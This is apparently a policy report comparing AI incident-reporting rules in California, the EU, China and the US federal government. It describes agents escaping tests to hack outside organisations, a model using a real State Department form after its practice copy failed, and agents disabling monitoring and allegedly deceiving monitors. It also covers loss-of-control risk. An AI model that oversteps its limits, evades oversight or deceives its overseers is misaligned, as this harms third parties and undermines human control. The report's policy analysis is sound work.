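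In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department in May and August. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a department website and used that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said the model hadn't compromised its systems. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

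OpenAI also filed a serious incident report with the European Commission about agents that took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Commission hasn't said when the report arrived or which provision it came under. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

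Applying the definitions of a reportable incident to these events gives mostly negative or uncertain answers:

| Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to state officials | Disputed; OpenAI notified the AI Office |
| Anthropic models' break-ins at three organisations | Probably not reportable | Disputed; Anthropic informed EU officials |
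| OpenAI agents' takeover of a German wiki | Probably not reportable | Doubtful; OpenAI filed a report |
| Anthropic model's 20 visa applications | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Anthropic model's false police tip | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |

### Why California's law did not apply

In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported the state's view that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The reason is fairly clear from the statute, which counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. There is no sign that the attack hurt anyone, and as far as the public knows, it caused far less than $1 billion of damage.

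The state might have had an argument under the deception category, which doesn't require an injury. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking. The Attorney General now alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in this incident, and that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Leaving the test environment wouldn't by itself prove deception, since an agent can leave a badly built one without deceiving anybody.

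A later disclosure fits the category better. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deception, and the catastrophic risk rose materially, OpenAI had to send California a confidential report. The public can't tell whether it did.

The New York and Illinois laws would not have done better, because they use California's definition.

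Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his stricter original bill, SB 1047. OpenAI also wanted a stronger law, and in August it asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

California had to get its information through a formal investigation instead. The Attorney General opened it in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, as Smalley reported in *California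 sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

During the investigation, OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. According to the complaint, it then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organisations affected. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Attorneys general from 15 other states, led by Iowa, went further than California by asking OpenAI to stop all the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

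### Did the EU duty apply?

Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. Others doubt that the Act applies to a model still being tested, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an open question in the Commission's inquiry. The disagreement is over which kinds of harm and which stages of a model's development the Act covers.

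The harm is hard to classify under the Act. The attack didn't kill anyone or bring down critical infrastructure. It might count as serious harm to property, if that phrase covers compromised servers. It might also have breached obligations that protect fundamental rights, if the agents reached enough personal data. The harm is easier to classify under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, because the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the Act's list of harms. A break-in at another company's servers fits that description well. But the Code is voluntary, so it doesn't settle what the Act requires of developers that haven't signed it.

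The harder problem is that the Act excludes research and development before release, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental versions of its models. On a strict reading, a developer doesn't have to report incidents involving a model it hasn't yet placed on the market, even if they affect other people's computers.

One reply is that signatories of the Code promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. The other is that the Commission treats a model that its developer keeps training as the same model, so the developer might have the same duties for an experimental version as for the released one. But under the second reply, a developer testing an entirely new model with no released predecessor might not have to report exactly the same attack, even though the harm to the victim would be the same.

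Hennis, who writes for a company that sells AI compliance training, doubts that the takeover of the German wiki caused any of the harms on the Act's list. He suggests that the Code made it easier for OpenAI to report the incident anyway, because under the Code a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

The Commission hasn't resolved any of this. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, it was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. In September the Commission was examining the wiki report and had announced no enforcement step. Euronews reported that by mid-October the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

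### What the rules miss

In September, the AI governance think tank GovAI published a brief on these problems, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, developers' own announcements, breached companies and government evaluators, and takes this as a sign that the reporting rules have important gaps. That evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because mandatory reports are confidential and the public wouldn't normally see them. California's law is better evidence of gaps, because it didn't require OpenAI to tell even the regulator.

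The most obvious gap in the rules is near misses. Some researchers count them as incidents (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025), but most official definitions require actual harm (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that AI developers in particular may see a dangerous event without ever seeing its result. If someone steals a model's weights, for instance, any harm happens on computers the developer can't observe. A rule that requires proof of harm may therefore never apply, or apply only when it's too late to act. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring countries to report even a single case.

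Gomez and colleagues built a similar list into an eight-part test for deciding which AI incidents need international attention. Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of weights, or loss of developer control triggers the highest response, even without confirmed harm. The July attack happened after they wrote, but it seems to fit the loss-of-control criterion. The only comparable trigger they found in the EU Act or SB 53 was California's deception category.

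GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California's law covers unreleased models, but its harm threshold excludes most of what might go wrong with them. The EU's threshold is lower, but its rules may not cover unreleased models.

A third gap is in the handling of incidents that are minor individually but serious together. Gomez and colleagues found no provision in California's law for combining related incidents, so 80 losses of control with the same cause would count as 80 separate events, each below the threshold. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial companies to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

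Gomez and colleagues tried their test on ten incidents, and combining cases changed some of the results. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, and these scored high enough for escalation only when assessed together.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so they can't easily be divided into incidents. By OpenAI's figures, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such harms the way banks monitor fraud. A company would agree on a normal level of harm, measure it continuously, and report abnormal changes. This would work only if companies measured the same things, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently use different categories.

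### Finding out, and finding out why

A deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident works only as well as the developer's monitoring. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip. If the tip had been reportable, even New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't have started running until late September. Such deadlines may also slightly discourage companies from looking for incidents, since finding one starts the deadline.

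GovAI's brief recommends more reliable ways to identify the agent responsible for an action. Without them, an organisation that finds an intruder in its systems may not know which developer to call. It also recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. An investigator can reconstruct a July event in late September only if the developer has kept the records.

Even a prompt report may not lead to a proper investigation. The EU requires signatories to write a root cause analysis of their own incidents, but GovAI notes that it doesn't require an independent external investigation, or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. The investigations of the Hugging Face attack were voluntary. They produced concrete lessons but had a limited scope and left important questions unanswered. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents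 and near misses, followed by a plan to fix the failure and a check that the developer has carried it out.

These proposals still focus on the companies that train the largest models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this leaves out much of the danger. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading computer worm. Developers usually can't see what people do with downloaded weights, so they can't report it.

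### The case against wider duties

Regulators could receive far more reports than they can read. The UK institute found 19 events in ten runs, and OpenAI found more than 80 in its own testing. A duty to report every near miss would add many more, since almost any successful attack on a model's safeguards could have caused harm in slightly different circumstances. Gomez and colleagues see the same danger with continuous harms, because regulators can't use a trigger that is always met to identify urgent cases.

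Candid reports also create legal risk. Hoefer points out that a good report shows what failed, when the company discovered it, and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's admission about the 80 losses of control and its October disclosure about disabled monitoring. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so saying less wouldn't necessarily have protected the company.

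A thorough account of how agents escaped could also help attackers by revealing a weakness in test environments that other developers use. Sending the account to a regulator creates another copy that attackers could steal, and sharing it across the industry, as GovAI proposes, creates many more. But if nobody shares it, other developers may keep running tests with the same flaw.

The objection about volume is the easiest to answer. Gomez and colleagues limit near misses to closely averted incidents that reveal a failure affecting other systems or countries, and many of these would lead to an alert rather than a full escalation. A regulator could ask for immediate reports of actual escapes and a periodic summary of lesser events. Large developers could add a count of near misses to the internal-use summaries they already send California, with little extra work. Any sensible version of this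 rule would require an immediate report of the Hugging Face attack, which counts as a near miss only because it caused none of the harms on California's list.

### Safe harbours

The usual answer to the legal risk is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some of the legal consequences of reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes one, along with a financial incentive for voluntary schemes. Developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Aviation investigators follow a related principle and look into near misses without assigning blame.

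If the safe harbour covered the conduct itself, a company could run careless tests and escape liability by promptly reporting the damage. Hugging Face might then have no remedy against OpenAI. A narrower rule would keep the report out of court but leave the underlying facts open to investigators, and the protection would lapse if the company reported late or left out something it knew. That version seems better to pilot, although it may not persuade every lawyer, because investigators could still use a protected report to decide where to look. It would still protect companies more than the Code's no-admission principle does.

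Safe harbours can't help with incidents that the developer hasn't noticed. Matias and Zhang would therefore extend reporting to the other organisations involved in deploying a model, and make reporting easier. They also want standards for handling conflicts of interest, since New York's law gives some of those involved a reason to stay quiet. Victims could report incidents too. Hugging Face, for example, knew about the July attack before OpenAI did. California already accepts reports from the public, though it doesn't have to review them.

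## What does China require?

China makes companies test a public chatbot and file it with the authorities before launch. In the EU and California, a developer decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. The Chinese tests mostly concern what a chatbot says to its users. They don't measure whether the underlying model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

### Which services need approval

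China's main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven central government agencies issued it, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. It applies to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model). It applies regardless of training compute or revenue, so it covers a public chatbot built on a small model but not a huge model that a company trains and uses only for its own research.

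The Measures regulate services and don't mention open weights, so it is unclear whether a company that only posts a model for download has to file anything. This could be a large gap. The government's planning agency said in July that worldwide downloads of Chinese models had passed 10 billion, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, a news item on the planned AI law.

Only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" need a security assessment and a filing. The Measures don't define the phrase. Almost any chatbot open to the public could influence opinion, but a tool that summarises records for a few hospitals probably couldn't.

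If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. Foreign companies can also go through China's filing process. Apple's AI features for iPads and laptops had completed a filing by November, according to a headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### From application to listing

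The company first assesses its own service, normally against the national standard described below. It then applies through the CAC's office in its province. That office checks the application and passes it to the national CAC, which completes the filing.

The algorithm filing is a separate step. Under 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company gives the CAC basic information about how its algorithm works and what it is for. The Interim Measures mention only this filing and the security assessment. The requirement to file the generative service itself, often called registering the model, developed in practice, though the CAC says it follows from the Measures.

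Companies that build on somebody else's model have a shorter process. For example, a travel agency whose assistant calls a filed model through an API only has to register the assistant with the provincial office.

The CAC publishes the totals every two months. Its November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reported 1,245 filed services and 955 locally registered applications as of 31 October. Of these, 133 services and 224 applications were new in September and October. Provincial offices keep their own lists, and Shanghai's had reached 211 services by August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). An application must show users the name of the model behind it and its filing or registration number.

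China's "filing" requirement works much more like a licence than a formality. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes it as a duty to register a model and pass a security assessment before deployment. The CAC's notice omits the number of applications refused, so outsiders can't work out how hard the process is.

The company's duties continue after launch. The law treats it as the producer of whatever its chatbot writes. When the company discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and remove that content, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

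### The tests

The detailed requirements are in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and built on a technical document of the same name that SAC/TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator some other way.

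The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content contrary to "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the state, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as harm to their health, reputation or privacy
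- two failings in sensitive services such as medical information, namely grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones

The first 29 count as "illegal and unhealthy information" when they appear in training data. The company checks each source by random sampling, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the company can't use the source. After these checks, it must filter all its data, and an assessor samples the filtered data.

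The company writes its own question banks to test the model's answers and updates them at least monthly. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other risks. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the topics of the remaining 870.

| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
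|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from the main bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the main bank | At least 90% acceptable |
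| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every delicate subject. Its questions must cover, among other things, China's political system, history, ethnic groups, "heroic martyrs", gender and health. A chatbot has to discuss these subjects, but in an acceptable way. The standard makes no exception for accurate answers that harm the national image, so a chatbot could lose marks for a truthful answer.

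### An example: a chatbot that refuses too much

Suppose a company tests a new text chatbot. People find 930 of 1,000 answers acceptable, and software accepts 912 of another 1,000, so both results are above 90%. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%). But it also refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6%), and the limit is 15 (5%). The standard requires every result to pass, so the chatbot fails the whole output test.

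The company retrains the chatbot to be less cautious. It now wrongly refuses only 12 questions, but it refuses only 283 of the dangerous ones. It needs to refuse 285, so it fails again. The company has to train the model to tell the two kinds of question apart, because making it more or less cautious isn't enough.

A chatbot could also pass by chance. One that wrongly refuses 6% of ordinary questions on average would still pass a test on a random sample of 300 about a quarter of the time, and the standard doesn't limit the number of attempts.

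A more serious weakness is that the marks are averages across all the risks. Suppose both question banks have the minimum size and the minimum number of questions on terrorism. A sample from the main bank would contain about 25 terrorism questions, and a sample from the refusal bank about 12. A chatbot that promoted terrorism every time would lose 2.5 percentage points on the first test and 4 on the second. If it did well on everything else, it would pass both, though a regulator who noticed would surely object.

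In a note to its translation of the standard, CSET says it is unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. Under the standard, companies are supposed to reassess a model after each important update, and some companies update theirs very often.

### Labels on AI output

The Interim Measures already required companies to label generated images and video. Since 1 September 2025, separate labelling measures have required two kinds of label on a wider range of content, including text and audio. A visible or audible label shows that AI made the content, and a hidden one in the file's metadata identifies the provider. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

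Online platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find no label but the uploader says AI made the content, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If they only detect traces of AI, they mark it as suspected AI-generated content.

These rules go further than the EU's or California's. The EU requires visible labels only on deepfakes and some public-interest text, and California no longer requires providers to offer them. California won't require platforms to detect hidden labels until January 2027. China also forbids people to remove or forge labels, although this ban is hard to enforce against someone who takes a screenshot.

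### Incidents and the Cybersecurity Law

The Interim Measures require companies to report illegal content but set no deadline. National rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to all network operators, do set deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other companies must report one to the CAC's provincial office within four hours. They must then send a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

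The duty to report starts with incidents the rules call "relatively major". These include leaks of more than a million people's personal information and direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). If thieves copied a Shanghai developer's model weights and caused a loss that large, the developer would probably have to report the theft the same day. Under the EU Code it would have five days, and in California it would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury.

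China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than the Western ones, but they apply to cybersecurity incidents and have little to do with AI in particular. They don't cover a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide, or a model that deceives its developer during internal use without doing damage.

TC260's *Emergency Response Guidelines*, issued in September 2025, come closer to AI incident rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automated monitoring of model inputs and outputs. But they are guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

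Legislators also amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that it now includes language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. This gives regulators a firmer basis for later rules, but the law doesn't specify which risks developers should assess. The amendments, in force since January 2026, also raised the maximum fine for the most damaging security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

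### Companion chatbots and agents

The main new rules of 2026 deal with emotional attachment. On 10 April, five agencies issued measures on "anthropomorphic interaction services", effective 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) notes that they exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction.

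Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, encourage emotional dependence, or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and repeat this in a pop-up or something equally noticeable to users who seem to be growing dependent. A service with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send a security assessment to the CAC's provincial office, according to *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (Zhang Wenjia and Cai Muhan, 2026).

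It is hard to decide which chatbots the rule covers. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, points out that people also form attachments to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and asks whether a rule based on the type of service can work. A user may start by asking a work assistant about spreadsheets and end up confiding in it every night. The exclusion seems to lapse once that happens, but the company may not know. Only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was a companion service.

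Chinese authorities have so far relied on warnings and restrictions for AI agents. An open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that the agent could misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, but private companies could still use it.

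### Are severe risks covered?

Chinese officials take severe AI risks seriously, at least in their policy documents. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and CNCERT published that September, warns of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control. The EU Code and California's SB 53 name similar risks. But the Framework is not binding, and the national standard's list of 31 risks does not directly include any of these.

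According to Zhang and colleagues, a February 2024 draft of the standard included an instruction for companies to pay attention to long-term risks, such as models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard leaves this out.

Some of the existing tests overlap with severe risks. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as an unacceptable answer. But the tests assess what the chatbot says with its safeguards in place, and nobody has to test what the model could do without them. The company in the earlier hacking example could file its model in China without measuring how difficult a hacking challenge the model can solve. If the weights later leaked, the refusals that earned the model a good score would offer little protection.

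Voluntary commitments fill part of the gap. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more joined an updated version of the commitments in July 2025, which also includes assessing misuse in "frontier fields". The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework. For risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, it sets "yellow lines", which call for extra safeguards, and "red lines", which a model must not cross.

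Few developers have shown that they follow anything similar. Zhang and colleagues found that MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments, had not published the safety frameworks they promised. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. Companies may be doing more than they publish, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the results.

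Zhang and colleagues suggest using the filing system to close the gap, by requiring a company to adopt a safety framework and pass tests for dangerous capabilities before the CAC registers its model. This looks more practical in China than in California, because the CAC already decides which services may launch and the standard already sets numerical pass marks. But the filing comes just before public release, so these checks would come too late to prevent a model from escaping during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. To address that risk, the duty would have to begin during training, as the EU Code's lighter tests do.

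### Compared with the EU and California

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Offering a service to the mainland public | Placing a general-purpose model on the market; more duties for systemic risk | Training a frontier model; more duties above $500 million revenue |
| Before release | Security assessment and filing | Developer's own assessment | Developer's own assessment |
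| Main concern | Content | Severe risks, plus documentation and copyright | Catastrophic risks |
| Models used only in-house | Outside the Interim Measures | Partly covered | Covered |
| What the public sees | Filed services and their numbers | Summaries, where necessary to reduce risk | Safety framework and transparency report |

China's rules cover far more companies than California's. China's list has 1,245 services, compared with a handful of models above California's threshold in mid-2026. Many of the services on the list are small products that no Western frontier law would cover, so the difference mainly reflects the purpose of the rules. Zou and Zhang describe the Interim Measures as aimed particularly at the safety of information content.

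Chinese users can easily check whether an application uses a filed model, and neither the EU nor California offers such a simple check. But users can't see how the model scored, which questions the company chose, or what changes the regulator requested. In what the public can see, China is closer to the EU than to California, because most of the detail in the EU goes only to the AI Office.

The CAC's strongest power is to keep a service off the market. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can apply the penalties in laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious. For a company that depends on its chatbot, suspension would usually cost more than a fine.

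Most enforcement figures come from campaigns. In June 2025 the CAC said that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and penalised about 3,700 accounts. Those totals include both unregistered applications and things like face-swapping tools and fake celebrity videos. They show that the regulator is active, but not how often it penalises developers for failing the safety standard.

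### Towards a general AI law

China still has no general AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that an official of the planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up work on one. Three days later, the legislature's standing committee ended a session without adopting one, though it ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

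New rules may cover more than content. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks to be set up quickly (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, describes planned standards that would start at development and partly address the risk of AI escaping human control. These standards would bring China closer to the EU Code and apply to models before they become public services. The government has given no timetable.

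## What does the US federal government require?

No US federal agency has a general power to keep a chatbot off the market until it passes required tests, as China's internet regulator does. No federal statute requires developers to assess severe risks or report dangerous behaviour by their models. Developers must obey older laws on securities, consumer protection and exports, but these cover only some of what can go wrong with AI. The White House has added orders, agreements and warnings, though companies can lawfully decline most of what it asks. It also wants Congress to override the state laws that are the only binding US rules written for frontier models.

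### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

For about a year, large developers had to report to the federal government. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were training, or planned to train, models with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't by itself create duties for private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some powers over industry for national defence.

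President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to end the Biden administration's measures regulating advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

After that, the government tested models only with their developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has since added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS. CAISI assesses a model's capabilities and their implications for national security before the model's public release. It can share its findings with the company but has no power to stop the release.

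The White House considered going further in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, described a process that would release models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that Trump signed on 2 June instead invites developers to give the government early access, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that it repeatedly describes the arrangement as voluntary. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for about a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. That is roughly the 20 business days that the EU Code considers suitable for most tests, so it could be enough time to find a problem, though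 perhaps not to fix one.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, according to CSIS. Officials could restrict access under export law, but they had no comparable power over safety testing.

### The September accord

According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. It included independent audits and protections against models getting into systems unexpectedly. Trump had also told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

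The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce when and how it will introduce technical controls |
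| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The companies will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The July attack on Hugging Face fits that description fairly well. Each company writes its own minimum standards, as it does with a safety framework in California, but California can fine a company for ignoring its framework. Nothing makes the accord legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

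### The demand for immediate disclosure

A few days after the accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

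The task force first acted after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications with the State Department. It told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Ignoring the demand does not itself break federal law, but it risks antagonising officials who have real powers in their other jobs. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and Michael is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

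At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the task force assigned Michael to build a reporting system that developers would use to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Officials didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

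By November, the task force was looking for ways to encourage reports. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software company's news page, says the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on the meeting, mentions encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, so it is unclear how far any protection would extend to developers. Even the broader protection Emergent describes would cover only action by federal agencies. It wouldn't have stopped California from suing OpenAI, and it wouldn't stop a victim from suing.

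### The practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA

The most detailed federal document on AI incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, joint guidance published on 16 October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

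The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in the order a developer would need them. Before an incident, the developer should build technical controls and prepare its staff. It should then watch for unexpected activity and check that its monitoring works. OpenAI learned of the July attack from the victim, which shows why that check matters. After finding an incident, the developer should collect evidence, shut down the activity, and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. The last three practices are to coordinate with those affected, notify the government, and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs and a root cause analysis.

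The guidance defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody told an agent to take and that breaks limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in control. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone or deception by the agent. The visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face both seem to meet it. California officials said the attack fell below their reporting threshold, so the voluntary guidance has a broader definition than California's reporting requirement.

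The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It excludes actions that an adversary caused. If instructions that an attacker hid in a web page had led Anthropic's model to the real visa form, the State Department would have seen the same result, but the event wouldn't have been a control incident. Michael's system is meant to cover such cases too.

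### The incident channel with China

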